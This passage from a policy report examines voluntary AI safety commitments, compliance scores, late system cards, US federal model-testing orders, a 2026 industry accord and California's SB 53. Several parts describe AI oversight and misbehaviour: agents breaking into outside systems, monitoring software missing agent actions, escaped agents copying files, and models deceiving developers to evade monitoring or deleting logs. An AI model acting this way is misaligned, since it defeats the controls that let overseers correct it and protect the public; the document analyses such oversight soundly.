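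The promise to share information is much looser. Suppose a company had discovered in late 2023 that its new model could help someone attack a power grid. The commitment did not specify which agency the company should inform, how soon, or in how much detail. The company had promised to "work toward" sharing such information and to join a forum where members could do so.

Under the fourth commitment, outsiders who find a weakness can report it to the company, perhaps for a reward known as a bug bounty, and the company can then fix it. But the company did not promise to warn anyone else, even if rival models were likely to have the same weakness.

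The July text also limits its model-specific promises to models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", and names GPT-4 and Claude 2 among the models at that frontier. It does not specify whether the frontier moves as better models appear. If the frontier does move, a company could release a model slightly weaker than the best one available without having to report on it.

The companies also did not agree on a way to check whether they were keeping the commitments. Fortune (2023) noted that some commitments called for outside oversight without saying who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable.

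### Scoring the companies

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examined how well all 16 signatories kept their promises. It divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company reports its model's limitations. A company earned a point only if public evidence showed that it met the criteria. For indicators about a particular model, the researchers used the company's flagship at the end of 2024, such as OpenAI's o1 or Meta's Llama 3.3.

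Two of the researchers independently scored every company and gave a source and a quotation for each score. They disagreed on 117 of the 480 scores, largely because the commitments were ambiguous and the companies' documents varied in detail. The whole team then settled the disagreements.

The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 25 points out of 30, or 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple came last with 4 points, or 13%, but it had signed only five months before the end of 2024. The seven original signatories averaged 69%, compared with 45% for the eight that joined in September 2023.

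The results for individual disclosures are more revealing than the totals:

| What the company did | Companies, out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Reported its model's capabilities | 16 |
| Reported inappropriate uses | 15 |
| Reported limitations specific to its model | 12 |
| Shared non-public safety information with other companies | 9 |
| Included AI in an existing bug bounty programme | 7 |
| Reported on risks to society | 7 |
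| Reported safety evaluations for severe risks | 5 |
| Reported the results of adversarial testing | 5 |
| Set up a bounty, contest or prize for finding weaknesses in its AI | 4 |
| Shared non-public safety information with the government | 2 |

Every company described what its model could do, which also helps market the model, but far fewer published the evidence a safety specialist would want. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for informing the government, through agreements that gave the US AI Safety Institute access to their models. All 16 companies belonged to the institute's consortium, but the researchers found no evidence that members used the consortium to give the government non-public information.

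The companies did worst on securing model weights. The researchers looked for security controls designed for the weights, a programme to detect insider threats, and limits on which employees could access the weights. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each showed two of these measures, Amazon and Google each showed one, and the other eleven showed none. The average is 17%, as reported in the study's abstract. The results section reports 23%, and the difference matches the three points that Palantir received by default because it was not known to develop frontier models.

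Companies whose models produced no sound or images also received all four watermarking points by default, which raised their totals. Half of Palantir's 14 points came from these two kinds of default.

### The limits of public evidence

A study of this kind shows only what an outsider can confirm, so it cannot distinguish a company that does nothing from one that acts without saying so. This matters most for the security of model weights. The companies had promised to protect the weights but not to explain how, so a company with excellent security and no public description of it would have scored zero.

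Wang and colleagues accept that complete openness about security could help attackers. But each of the three measures appeared in at least one company's public documents, so the other companies could probably disclose as much. If a company doesn't disclose its security measures, customers and legislators have no reason to assume that its model weights are safe.

Other scores also need careful reading. Google earned no point for sharing information with governments, yet Nolan and Kahn (2025) report in *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report* that it had given earlier Gemini models to Britain's AI Safety Institute for evaluation. The average score for outside reporting was only 34%. The commitment let companies either start a new bounty programme for AI weaknesses or add AI to an existing one, but the study gave a separate point for each. Eight companies, half of the signatories,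 had done at least one and so had kept the commitment as worded.

A company can also earn a point without showing that its measure works. Meta earned one for protecting children because it worked with two child protection organisations, although the researchers note that encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. All indicators count equally, so a training programme for students earns the same score as telling the government about a dangerous capability.

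The study also cannot show that the promises changed anything. The original signatories may have scored well because they already worked this way, which is the explanation the researchers favour.

In November 2024, Miller reported in *We follow safety commitments, say US AI players* that companies said they were working to fulfil their promises, while former employees and board members were warning legislators. Wang and colleagues disagreed with some of the companies' claims. For instance, Meta counted its public model documentation as information sharing, but the researchers gave credit only for information that was not already public. The wording of the commitments did not make clear which reading was right. The researchers recommend more precise wording and regular public reports on how each company keeps its promises.

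### The Seoul commitments

At a summit in Seoul on 21 May 2024, the British and South Korean governments announced that 16 companies had agreed to a more specific set of promises, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The text, reproduced in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), repeats nearly all of the White House promises in a single paragraph and adds a promise to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in France.

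Under the Seoul text, the framework should:

- define thresholds at which a risk becomes intolerable
- explain how the company will keep risks below them
- set out what happens if a model reaches a threshold

In the extreme case, the company promises not to develop or release the model at all. The EU's Code of Practice later called for a similar document from its signatories.

The signatories were also more international. They included Mistral from France, Samsung and Naver from South Korea, two organisations from the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu.ai from China. Elon Musk's xAI, which had not signed the White House commitments, joined as well. By the French summit in February 2025 there were 20 signatories, according to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute.

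Signatories promised to be open about how they carried out the commitments, unless this would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets to a degree out of proportion to the public benefit. They were to share more sensitive details with "trusted actors", including their home governments, "as appropriate". Under this promise, OpenAI would share information with the US government and Zhipu with the Chinese government, though the two governments have very different aims.

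A few companies had already written safety frameworks in 2023, but the Seoul deadline gave others a reason to do the same. In 2025 researchers graded the frameworks of twelve developers. The quality varied, since each company chose its own thresholds and no outsider had to approve them.

Companies had a weaker record on promises to give access to their models. Four leading developers agreed at the British summit in November 2023 to let governments test their models before release. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* cites a Politico report from April 2024 that three of them had still not given Britain's institute that access. Computer Weekly asked the British government whether voluntary commitments were enough, and the government replied that the Seoul agreements "speak for themselves".

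### Late and missing system cards

Because Wang and colleagues scored models from the end of 2024, their results do not reflect several well-known failures in 2025. These concerned system cards, the reports in which developers describe a model, its tests and its safeguards. (Google and xAI call them model cards.)

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro as a "preview" in late March 2025 without a model card, though it promoted the model as its most capable. On 2 April a spokesperson told Nolan and Kahn that Google had tested the model before release and that documentation was "forthcoming". Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) is dated 16 April, about three weeks after the release. It was six pages long, and an AI governance expert quoted by Kahn and Nolan (2025) called it "meager".

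Google stated in the card that it would publish a detailed technical report only after the 2.5 series became generally available. Under this policy, the public could use a powerful model for months before seeing the full report, as long as Google called the model a preview. A longer report appeared in late June.

In August, 60 British lawmakers signed an open letter, published by the campaign group PauseAI, accusing Google of "a troubling breach of trust". As Nolan (2025) describes in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*, the lawmakers asked Google to treat a model as deployed once the public can use it, and to name the outside testers. Google replied that it was keeping its commitments and that Britain's AI Security Institute, formerly the Safety Institute, had tested Gemini 2.5. Google had not answered in April when asked whether the institute had tested the model,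 so the pressure did produce some information.

OpenAI released Deep Research, a tool that searches the web and writes reports, several weeks before publishing its system card. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, obtained some information about the safety tests by asking for it. OpenAI decided not to publish a card for GPT-4.1 because it was "not a frontier model" and OpenAI's own reasoning models beat it on many benchmarks. That argument fits the limited scope of the 2023 commitments, but it lets the developer decide which models need a report, and a weaker model can still be widely used. Some test results did become public. When GPT-4.1 was added to ChatGPT, VentureBeat reported that it did worse than o3 on a standard test of resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around safeguards.

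xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a card, although it had signed the Seoul commitments. The company did not answer when Fortune (2025) asked whether a card existed. Dan Hendrycks, who advises xAI on safety, denied that it had done no safety testing and said that it had tested for dangerous capabilities, but he gave no results. According to Futurism, a researcher named Marks complained that Google and OpenAI at least tested their models and documented the findings, whereas xAI did not. Without a card, outsiders could not tell at the time which of the two men was right. xAI's model card for Grok 4, dated 20 August 2025, reports evaluations of misuse, of the model's tendencies, and of biological, chemical and cyber capabilities.

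The three companies' responses differed in usefulness. Google gave a reason for the delay and eventually published its findings. OpenAI gave a reason for publishing no card for GPT-4.1. xAI did not answer Fortune's questions but published results the month after the release. Even Google's card came too late for customers who had to decide in March whether to use the model.

### Did the promises delay laws or prepare them?

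Critics argue that the companies gained goodwill with little effort. Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* reports that Biden called the commitments "real" and "concrete", but that adherence was "patchy" a year later. Hindi (2024) reports in *Hickok* that Merve Hickok, a lecturer at the University of Michigan, was among those calling for binding regulation at that point. The compliance scores support part of the critics' argument, since companies were most open about what helped to sell their products.

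It is harder to show that the promises delayed legislation. Congress still has not passed a general disclosure law for AI developers, but it often fails to legislate on technology for other reasons. The White House described the commitments as "only a first step in developing and enforcing binding obligations". Some supporters agreed. Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, wrote in its *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) that the commitments were a valuable first step that had to lead to binding rules.

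Defenders point out that the promises created expectations that later laws made binding. Before 2023 a developer that published no safety report broke no promise. By 2025 journalists and legislators could quote Google's own words back to it. Several later duties also resemble the commitments:

| Promise | Similar legal duty | Evidence of a link |
|---|---|---|
| Share risk information with governments (2023) | Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers of the most powerful models to report safety test results to the federal government | The White House said that the order built on the commitments |
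| Report capabilities and limitations (2023) | The EU AI Act requires information for downstream providers, and California requires public reports on new frontier models | Similar content |
| Protect model weights (2023) | The EU AI Act requires security for models with systemic risk | Similar content |
| Publish a safety framework (2024) | California requires large frontier developers to publish one | Close match in content |

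Only the executive order has a documented link to the 2023 commitments. The European Commission had proposed the AI Act in 2021, and European and American legislators were reacting to the same risks, so similar wording does not prove that one text was based on another.

The case for the Seoul frameworks is more persuasive. Once a dozen companies had written one, none of them could plausibly tell a legislator that it was impossible. But legislators who adopt an industry practice may also adopt its weaknesses. For example, under the EU's Code of Practice, developers still choose their own risk thresholds, though they must justify them to the AI Office.

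The 2023 promises have no clear end date. The companies intended to keep them until regulations covering "substantially the same issues" came into force, but the text does not specify which government's regulations count. A company could argue that European or Californian law has already released it from the promises, even though neither requires it to tell the US federal government about a dangerous capability. The executive order was the first attempt to make the promise to report such capabilities to the federal government binding, and President Trump cancelled it in January 2025. In September 2026 his administration also turned to voluntary commitments, in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence.

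## US federal access to unreleased models and the 2026 White House accord

Since 2023 the US federal government has tried three ways to find out what frontier developers are building. President Biden ordered companies to report to the Commerce Department. President Trump revoked that order, then invited companies to submit unreleased models for testing. He later signed an accord with six of them on internal controls and audits.

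| | Executive Order 14110 (October 2023) | Executive Order 14409 (June 2026) | Accord on Super Intelligence (September 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the company discloses | Training plans, security measures, safety test results, large computing clusters | The model itself, for testing | An auditor's findings on its controls |
| Recipient | Commerce Department | Federal agencies, with the National Security Agency (NSA) deciding which models count | A committee of the company's own board |
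| Compulsion | Defense Production Act | None | None, though Trump calls it "morally binding" |
| Timing | From the planning of a training run onwards | Up to 30 days before selected partners get the model | No date for the findings |

### Biden's reporting order

The first order, the Executive Office of the President's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct private industry for national defence. It directed the Commerce Department to require reports from companies developing, or showing an intention to develop, a "dual-use foundation model". The order defined this as a general model with at least tens of billions of parameters that could seriously endanger security, the economy or public health, for example by helping amateurs make biological weapons or by deceiving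 the people who supervise it. A model counted even if its developer had added safeguards, such as filters in a chatbot.

Companies had to report:

- current and planned training, and how they protected it against sophisticated attackers
- who owned and held the model's weights, and how they kept them secure
- the results of red-team tests, and what they had done in response

The tests were meant to follow guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department. Until that guidance existed, companies had to hand over the results of any tests they had run on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, influence over real or virtual events, and self-replication. Kolt and colleagues warn that a duty to share results may lead some developers to test less. Their warning applies directly to this interim requirement, because a company that had not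 run these tests had no results to report.

The order set provisional thresholds, which the Commerce Department could replace:

| Who had to report | Threshold |
|---|---|
| Developers of most models | More than 10²⁶ operations in training |
| Developers of models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA | More than 10²³ operations in training |
| Owners of computing clusters | A theoretical capacity of 10²⁰ operations per second, in one data centre with fast connections between the machines |

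The general threshold was ten times higher than the EU's. The developer of Heron, the hypothetical European model that took 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations to train, would have had extra duties in the EU but none in the US. The threshold for biological models was a thousand times lower than the general one, presumably because a small model trained mainly on genetic sequences can still be dangerous.

The cluster threshold fits the general one well. A cluster at the threshold, running at full theoretical speed, would reach 10²⁶ operations in:

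*10²⁶ ÷ 10²⁰ = 10⁶ seconds, or about 12 days*

Real training runs use well under full capacity. At 40% of capacity, the same run would take about 29 days, so the order covered machines that could train a reportable model in roughly a month.

The cluster reports were valuable because they gave the government a second source of information about training runs. The owner of a cluster had to disclose its location and computing power, even if the owner didn't develop models. Officials could have compared these reports with the declared training runs and asked how owners were using the other clusters. The EU's AI Office has no comparable list to help it find undeclared models.

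In September 2024 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a permanent rule that would have required companies to report every quarter on large training runs under way or planned for the next six months, and then to answer the bureau's questions. The bureau had not finalised the rule when Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

The revocation of Biden's order ended the only federal duty to report a frontier model's safety test results. The order had a serious limitation, because it gave the Commerce Department no express power to delay a release after a bad result. But companies had to report their results, so the department would have learned of the danger early.

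### From 90 days to 30

The Trump administration became interested in unreleased models after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos in April 2026. The model was so good at finding software vulnerabilities that Anthropic gave it only to a small group of partners, such as banks and large technology companies. The Treasury secretary and the chair of the Federal Reserve called Wall Street executives to an urgent meeting about the model (O'Brien, 2026, *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one*).

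Trump was due to sign an order on testing such models on 21 May, but cancelled the ceremony because he disliked the text. "We're leading China, we're leading everybody," he told reporters, saying he did not want to endanger that lead. Politico published a draft the next day. The draft included a request for 90 days of access to each model, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished*. The article also cites a consultant who attributed the delay to objections from industry and from David Sacks, a venture capitalist who had advised the White House on AI.

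Trump signed a revised order on 2 June without a ceremony. IAPP's *Unpacking the White House executive order on frontier AI cybersecurity* confirms that it cut the review period from 90 days to 30. O'Brien writes that some in the industry had expected a longer review, so the companies probably did not all support the cut.

The Democratic senator Mark Warner welcomed the order, but said the administration was having to "redo something it hastily dismantled in its first year".

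### How testing works under the 2026 order

The text of Executive Order 14409, the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), directs several agencies to design a voluntary framework with developers. It would work like this:

1. A developer asks the government whether a model it is building is a "covered frontier model".
2. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners".
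3. The developer and the government choose those partners together. They use their early access to strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure, such as banks, hospitals and utilities.

The order counts the 30 days back from the release to partners, although news reports often describe them as a review period before public release. If a developer plans to give a model to selected banks on 1 October and to everyone on 1 November, government testers could have it from 1 September, two months before the public. The order does not specify when the 30 days begin if the developer skips the partner stage.

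Thirty days is also the maximum, so a developer that offers only three days of access still fits the description. The full period contains about 21 working days, close to the 20 that are enough to evaluate most risks under the EU's Code of Practice. That may be enough for an agency with its tests ready, but it leaves little time to fix a safeguard and test it again. The 90 days in the draft would have allowed several rounds of fixes and retesting.

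The order defines a covered frontier model by its "advanced cyber capabilities" alone. A model that could guide a novice through making a biological virus would not qualify unless it was also good at hacking. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes this as part of a shift from AI safety, such as aligning models with human values, towards AI security.

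### A classified threshold

The director of the NSA, which intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's most sensitive networks, decides which models qualify. The director must consult other officials, including the head of CISA, the civilian cybersecurity agency. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) calls this the most consequential part of the order for developers, and stresses that an intelligence agency makes the final decision rather than a civilian body like NIST.

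The tests are classified, and Cooley's *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* (2026) contrasts them with the EU's published criteria. A European developer can work out from its own training plan whether it will cross 10²⁵ operations, whereas an American developer has to ask the government. The order lets the agencies share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate" but does not require them to publish the framework. The public therefore has no right to learn which models the government has tested, what the testers may do with them, or how the results affected a release.

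The government has good reasons to classify the tests. A published test of hacking ability would show attackers which weaknesses the NSA worries about, and developers could train their models to score just below the threshold. Neither reason requires secrecy about how many models the government has tested or what kinds of conditions it asks developers to accept.

Breaking Defense (2026) argues that the framework is voluntary but the NSA's oversight is not, because the order directs the agency to develop its benchmarks whether or not companies cooperate. This is true of classification, since the NSA can test any model on the market and declare it a covered frontier model without the developer's consent. But the order does not require developers to hand over models before release, and one clause states that it does not authorise compulsory licensing or clearance of new models.

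### The Commerce Department's testing centre and the companies

On the civilian side, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests models under agreements with their developers. CAISI is part of NIST and was called the US AI Safety Institute until 2025. Anthropic and OpenAI signed the first two agreements in August 2024, giving the institute access to major new models before and after release. According to the consultancy EY, the administration announced on 5 May 2026, four weeks before Trump's order, that several leading developers had voluntarily agreed to give CAISI access to models before release.

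Such access has already helped Anthropic and OpenAI strengthen their safeguards. But the Congressional Research Service points out that the 2024 agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests or include all frontier developers.

The 2026 order does not name CAISI and gives NIST only a consulting role. A developer may therefore deal with CAISI under a separate agreement and with the NSA under the order. This has some advantages. CAISI's agreements do not depend on the classified threshold for hacking ability, and company engineers may speak more freely to a standards agency than to an intelligence service. But the two offices may have trouble sharing findings, because a civilian tester may lack the clearance to learn why the NSA is worried.

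Anthropic, Google and OpenAI called the order an important step, and Anthropic said it looked forward to helping the White House carry it out. They have good reason to support it, because it imposes no duties on them and may spare them stricter rules. The Congressional Research Service warns that the framework will leave gaps if major developers decline to take part, if the criteria are too narrow, or if the review is too short to reveal the risks. It adds that collecting sensitive details of many models in federal systems would give spies an attractive target.

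### The four layers of the accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's name for AI. The accord followed a series of incidents in which AI agents broke into outside systems. Amazon and Microsoft, which had signed the 2023 promises, did not sign it.

The document is one page long. Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) quotes or paraphrases most of it. Each company promises four "layers of controls and audits":

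1. **Internal controls** monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, in areas such as cybersecurity and biological and chemical threats. They should also ensure that models do not hack into systems or enter them in unintended ways.
2. **An internal team** checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. **An outside auditor or evaluator** independently assesses whether the controls work.
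4. **An independent committee of the board** oversees the work, receives reports from the first three layers and ensures that the company fixes what they find.

The first layer is broader than the June order because it covers biological threats and models that escape their instructions. It also applies during training, so if companies carried out the accord fully, it would cover models they never release, which most disclosure laws do not.

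In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026), Basu sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The signatories disagreed about how much they had achieved. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told reporters it was only "a start", while David Sacks praised the companies for "accepting responsibility". According to the accord itself, it may make sense to turn the steps into law over time.

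In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the Cato Institute, a think tank, Londoño (2026) gives a libertarian argument for the accord. He sees it as a path towards a standard of self-regulation and in many ways a positive step, although it leaves questions open. Companies can revise such a standard more quickly than Congress can amend a law, and the signatories have agreed to meet regularly to do so.

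### Where the auditor's findings go

The auditor reports to the board committee. The accord names no government agency as a recipient and does not require the company to publish anything. It states that the four layers will give customers and the public "confidence" in the technology, but neither group has a right to see the audit results, so their confidence would have to rest on the fact that an audit took place.

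Suppose an auditor discovers that a company's monitoring software fails to record one in twenty actions by its internal AI agents. The auditor tells the committee, which should make the company repair the software. If the directors postpone the repair until after a product launch, the auditor has no one else to tell under the accord. Another company with the same flaw would learn of the problem only if the first company chose to mention it at one of the companies' regular meetings.

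Reporting to the board still has some value. A written warning makes it harder for directors to claim later that they did not know, and an independent auditor may tell them what the staff have left out. But directors answer to shareholders, who bear only a small part of the harm if a model causes a disaster.

The company also chooses and pays the auditor. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, an opinion article for Fortune, asks who will audit the auditors and says the deal has a giant loophole. Her firm sells accredited AI assessments and would gain from stricter rules on who may do this work, but her question is fair because the accord, as reported, sets no qualifications for auditors, no minimum access to models and no test of independence. An auditor could inspect only a company's written procedures, without trying to make a model misbehave.

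It would help a good deal if AI companies also published a page stating who examined their controls, what access the auditor had, and whether it found serious failures. Companies listed on a stock exchange do something similar when they publish their auditor's opinion on their accounts but keep the detailed working papers private.

### The December deadlines

The accord originally had no dates. On 3 December 2026 the companies met the administration's AI task force, and the White House announced the following deadlines, listed by Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*:

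| Deadline | What each company should do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up a team of its own staff to check that models are safe |
| 31 December 2026 | Engage an outside auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a plan, with dates, for introducing technical controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Adopt minimum standards for these controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance |

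The pledges remain voluntary, and Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline. A company may also hire its auditor a month before it has the standards the auditor is supposed to judge it by. The board committee could hold its first meeting on 31 January with no audit findings to discuss.

The plan for technical controls is the only item that the companies must "announce", so it may be the only one that outsiders can read. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the plan should explain how a company will monitor models' alignment "around critical areas" and keep the models from entering systems in unexpected ways. A detailed plan would at least let researchers judge whether the proposed controls could work.

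### The task force's demand for incident reports

The Super Intelligence Force, a government task force, also told companies in October to report and immediately correct any rogue behaviour by their products. Its leaders warned that late reports, inadequate fixes and attempts to avoid responsibility "will not be tolerated". *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) describes the instruction as a rare attempt by the administration to exert more power over AI companies.

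The director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, chairs the task force. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that one of his deputies on the task force, the defence undersecretary Emil Michael, is responsible for a reporting system that should give the government early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. The task force held its first official meeting on 15 October, which gives it until 12 February 2027 to settle how the government should handle AI. It discussed no new laws or rules at that meeting.

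Through this system, the government could learn of an accident that only the board would hear about under the accord, but it might not learn of a weakness that an auditor found before any accident. The warning includes no legal penalty, so a company has to guess what "will not be tolerated" means.

### Is secret testing oversight or state control?

Secret testing by security agencies can be very effective oversight. The NSA knows more about attacks on computer systems than almost any outside evaluator, and it can test a model itself without relying on the developer's description. It can also act on what it finds. The June order creates a clearinghouse, led by the Treasury, that brings agencies, AI companies and infrastructure operators together to find software flaws and distribute repairs. If testers discover that a new model can break into the software that controls a city's water pumps,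 they can have the flaw repaired before the model comes out, whereas publishing the result first would endanger the city's residents.

The same test could also help the government attack foreign networks. An intelligence agency that learns of a flaw in widely used software may prefer to keep it secret and exploit it, and outsiders would have no way to notice because the process is classified. Three days after the June order, Trump signed a memorandum telling the national security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models "broadly available to national security professionals". The agencies that assess a model's dangers therefore also want to use it.

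The framework also gives officials influence over who obtains a model, since they help choose the trusted partners. When Trump signed the order, O'Brien quoted Londoño's concern that giving the NSA's director so much discretion was a "dangerous precedent", which the government could use against companies it was in conflict with. He mentioned Anthropic, which was then fighting the administration over a Pentagon contract. The White House denied wanting general control and wrote that it was "NOT conducting oversight of all new models".

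The June order disclaims any licensing power, but the administration's treatment of Anthropic makes that disclaimer less reassuring. The Congressional Research Service reported in July that the administration had required Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced cyber capabilities. A real danger may have justified the suspension, but it shows that the government can halt a model, and developers will take that into account when deciding whether to "volunteer" their next one. In this respect the American framework resembles China's filing procedure. An important difference is that the Chinese tests mainly cover prohibited content, while the American order does not call for testing a model's political opinions. However, China publishes its main pass marks and a list of the services that have passed.

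Secret testing is therefore both oversight and state control, and the balance between them depends on officials whose decisions the public cannot examine. The June order does not require independent review or public reporting of the tests. An independent body with security clearance, such as a congressional committee, could check whether the NSA applied the same threshold to every company and whether it passed on the flaws it found for repair. The agencies could also publish how many models they tested and how many flaws they had repaired each year without helping attackers.

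### The bills before Congress

Congress could replace these voluntary arrangements with legal duties, but had not by early December 2026. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* describes three proposals that would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of frontier models and let the government block dangerous ones, without overriding stronger state laws. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would impose the strictest pre-release requirement, since companies would need approval for advanced models. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models take unintended actions that harm others, though most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. The Congressional Research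 Service mentions an older bill, the Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act of 2025, which would require evaluations of certain models before companies deploy them.

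## California's and New York's disclosure laws for frontier developers

While Congress considers these bills, some states have already made disclosure compulsory. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois also has a frontier AI law, according to *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank. Developers' dealings with the federal government are still mostly voluntary, but California can fine a large developer that doesn't publish a safety framework or doesn't follow the one it published.

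### How the bill became narrower

SB 53 is the smaller successor to SB 1047, a 2024 bill by the same state senator, Scott Wiener. SB 1047 would have created a state board to oversee safety rules for frontier models. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it and convened a group of experts, whose June 2025 report became the basis for SB 53.

Legislators then weakened the new bill to meet objections. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis written days before the bill passed, lists the changes:

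| Subject | Earlier version | Final version |
|---|---|---|
| Independent audits | Required from 2030 | Not required |
| Maximum fine | $10 million | $1 million |
| Annual revenue at which the fuller duties begin | $100 million | $500 million |
| Risk assessments of models used internally | Public | Confidential summaries for the state |
| Some types of safety incident | Reportable without harm | Reportable only if harm results |
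| Whistleblower protection | Included contractors | Employees only |

Anthropic supported the bill, while several technology industry groups opposed it or demanded amendments. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI lobbied against the bill but asked for a stronger law in August 2026.

### Who has to disclose

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as a general model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, the same figure used in Biden's cancelled order. By the usual rule of thumb, training a model with a trillion parameters on 20 trillion tokens of text takes about 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations, so it would qualify. Later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning count toward the total, so a model initially trained with 8 × 10²⁵ operations would also qualify if its developer used another 3 × 10²⁵ to improve it.

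Anyone who trains such a model, or has begun to, is a "frontier developer". Those with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, including their affiliates' revenue, are "large frontier developers". They have most of the duties, and only they can be fined under SB 53. A new laboratory with billions of dollars from investors but little revenue could therefore train a frontier model, fail to report an incident and face no fine under the law.

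### What the public can read

Every large frontier developer must publish a safety framework on its website and comply with it. The framework must describe how the company approaches ten subjects, including the capability thresholds it uses to identify catastrophic risks, its safeguards, outside assessment, protection of unreleased weights, and risks from its own use of its models. The company must review the framework every year and, within 30 days of making a material change, publish the new version and a justification.

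The second public document is a transparency report, which a developer must publish before or when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. A smaller developer's report needs only basic facts, such as the release date, supported languages, intended uses and a way to contact the company. A large developer must add summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, the role of outside evaluators, and other steps it took under its framework. It may put all this in its system card.

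The deadline should prevent late reports like Google's for the "preview" of Gemini 2.5 Pro. SB 53 counts a model as deployed once a third party can use it, unless the access is mainly for developing or evaluating the model. A company could claim that a public preview is an evaluation, but that claim would be weak if it was advertising the preview to customers.

Companies may redact trade secrets and anything that would endanger public safety, national security or their own cybersecurity. They must describe what they removed and why, as far as those concerns permit, and keep the unredacted text for five years.

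### What only the state can read

| Document | Recipient | When |
|---|---|---|
| Summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use | Cal OES, the governor's emergency services office | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the company sets |
| Report of a critical safety incident | Cal OES | Within 15 days of discovery |
| Warning of imminent death or serious injury | An appropriate authority, such as the police | Within 24 hours |
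| Employee's report of danger or a violation | Attorney general, or a federal authority | No deadline |

The summaries, incident reports and employee reports are exempt from California's Public Records Act, so a journalist can't obtain them with a records request. From 2027, Cal OES must send the legislature and the governor an annual report with anonymised, combined information about incidents. If only two or three companies have reported incidents, the report may have to be vague to protect trade secrets.

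The internal-use summary is the most unusual item because it covers models that a company may never sell, whereas China's filing rules and the EU's Model Reports depend on a public service or a release. But Cal OES receives only the summary, and SB 53 gives it no power to demand the full assessment, test the model or delay a release. Officials alarmed by a summary could refer the concern to the attorney general, who can sue if the company has broken the law.

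Cal OES puts its web page for these reports, *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, under the state's Cybersecurity Integration Center. That placement makes sense for a report of an AI-assisted hack, but a summary on biological weapons would need readers with other expertise.

### What counts as a critical safety incident

The definition has four clauses, each with a condition that excludes some serious events:

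| Event | Further condition | Invented event outside the clause |
|---|---|---|
| Someone accesses, changes or copies a model's weights without permission | It results in death or bodily injury | Spies steal the weights, and nobody is hurt |
| A catastrophic risk materialises | Harm results | An agent's cyberattack causes $900 million of damage and no injuries |
| People lose control of a model | It causes death or bodily injury | An escaped agent copies another company's files |
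| A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring | It happens outside a test designed to provoke this, and shows materially increased catastrophic risk | A model deletes its logs during such a test |

The second clause depends on the law's definition of catastrophic risk, which requires more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The model must also have given expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded its developer's or user's control. A hundred separate attacks that each did $20 million of damage would total $2 billion, but none would meet the threshold. A fall in a company's share price does not count as damage.

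The injury conditions reflect the late amendment that limited certain types of incident to those causing actual harm. They make the law easier to apply, since a company can usually tell whether someone was hurt, and they spare Cal OES many minor reports. They also remove much of the early warning that would let officials alert likely targets before anyone uses a stolen model. Under the EU's Code of Practice, a signatory must report the theft of weights within five days even if nobody has been injured, so an American company might have to report a theft in California to the EU but not to the state.

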